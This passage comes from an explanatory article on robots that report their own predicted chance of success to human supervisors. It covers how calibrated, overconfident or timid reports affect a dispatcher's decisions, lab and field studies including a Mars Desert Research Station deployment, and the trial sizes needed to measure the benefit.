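Without a report, she knows only that 60 percent of runs succeed, which is too few to justify approval. Accurate reports are worth 0.425 points per run to her. Overconfident reports leave her worse off than no report, because they lead her to approve hard runs that she would otherwise cancel. Some people in the grid-world study followed random reports, which shows that this danger is real.

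The timid reports in the last row leave a good truck underused, and they may do more damage over time. A dispatcher who notices that runs rated 0.6 succeed nine times in ten may decide that the reports are always too low and begin to approve runs rated 0.2 as well. She would then earn the same −0.60 as with the overconfident reports. Both sets of reports rank the maps perfectly, so an engineer could recalibrate them before the dispatcher learns to ignore them. The engineer would also have to tell her about the change, since her own correction would now be wrong.

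Sheidlower and colleagues leave open whether people's expectations come to match a robot's true success rate with repeated use. Someone who watches a truck make its first five deliveries safely may stop reading the report, although a truck with a 70 percent success rate completes five in a row about one time in six. A display could show how past reports compared with results, such as "of the last 50 runs rated about 0.7, 34 succeeded", so that the dispatcher doesn't have to rely only on her recent memory.

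### From online games to real supervision

The participants in the online experiments were paid small amounts to supervise unfamiliar robots, and they lost a few points if a truck was captured. A professional dispatcher might be held responsible for a destroyed vehicle, and after several months she would know which roads cause trouble. Her experience could make the reports less useful, or help her notice when they are wrong. She may also supervise ten trucks at once, which would leave her less time to read each truck's display.

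Studies with physical robots partly reproduce this setting. Israelsen and colleagues mention an experiment in which people could watch a real robot succeed or fail, with findings similar to those of the online studies. *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission* may describe the same experiment. In that paper, 21 people did other tasks while using a ground robot that updated its predictions as it explored. This is closer to a supervisor's job than a game that fills the whole screen, but with 21 people, the study could detect only a large effect if different people used different displays.

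A six-member crew also used the robot outside the laboratory, for two weeks at the Mars Desert Research Station in Utah, where volunteers live as if they were on Mars. Before each job, the robot reported whether it was likely to reach the area, avoid obstacles and have enough battery to return. After some early technical trouble, it completed every survey the crew requested, according to the University of Colorado Boulder. *Competency-Aware Collaborative Robotic Surface Exploration* (Conlon, Sawicki and colleagues, 2025) is a study of the deployment.

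We can't tell from a perfect record whether the reports helped, because no second crew used the robot without them, and a robot that never fails gives its users no chance to benefit from a warning. The mission showed why a report has to make sense by itself. The crew could reach Conlon only by email, with a delay of at least eight to ten minutes each way, so nobody could quickly explain what a score meant.

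A company that wants stronger evidence can randomly assign deliveries to each display and compare total costs, including the cost of runs that supervisors wrongly cancelled. It would need about 200 deliveries with each display, more than a short trial provides, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in failures from 20 to 10 percent. It would need still more if only a few dispatchers make all the decisions.
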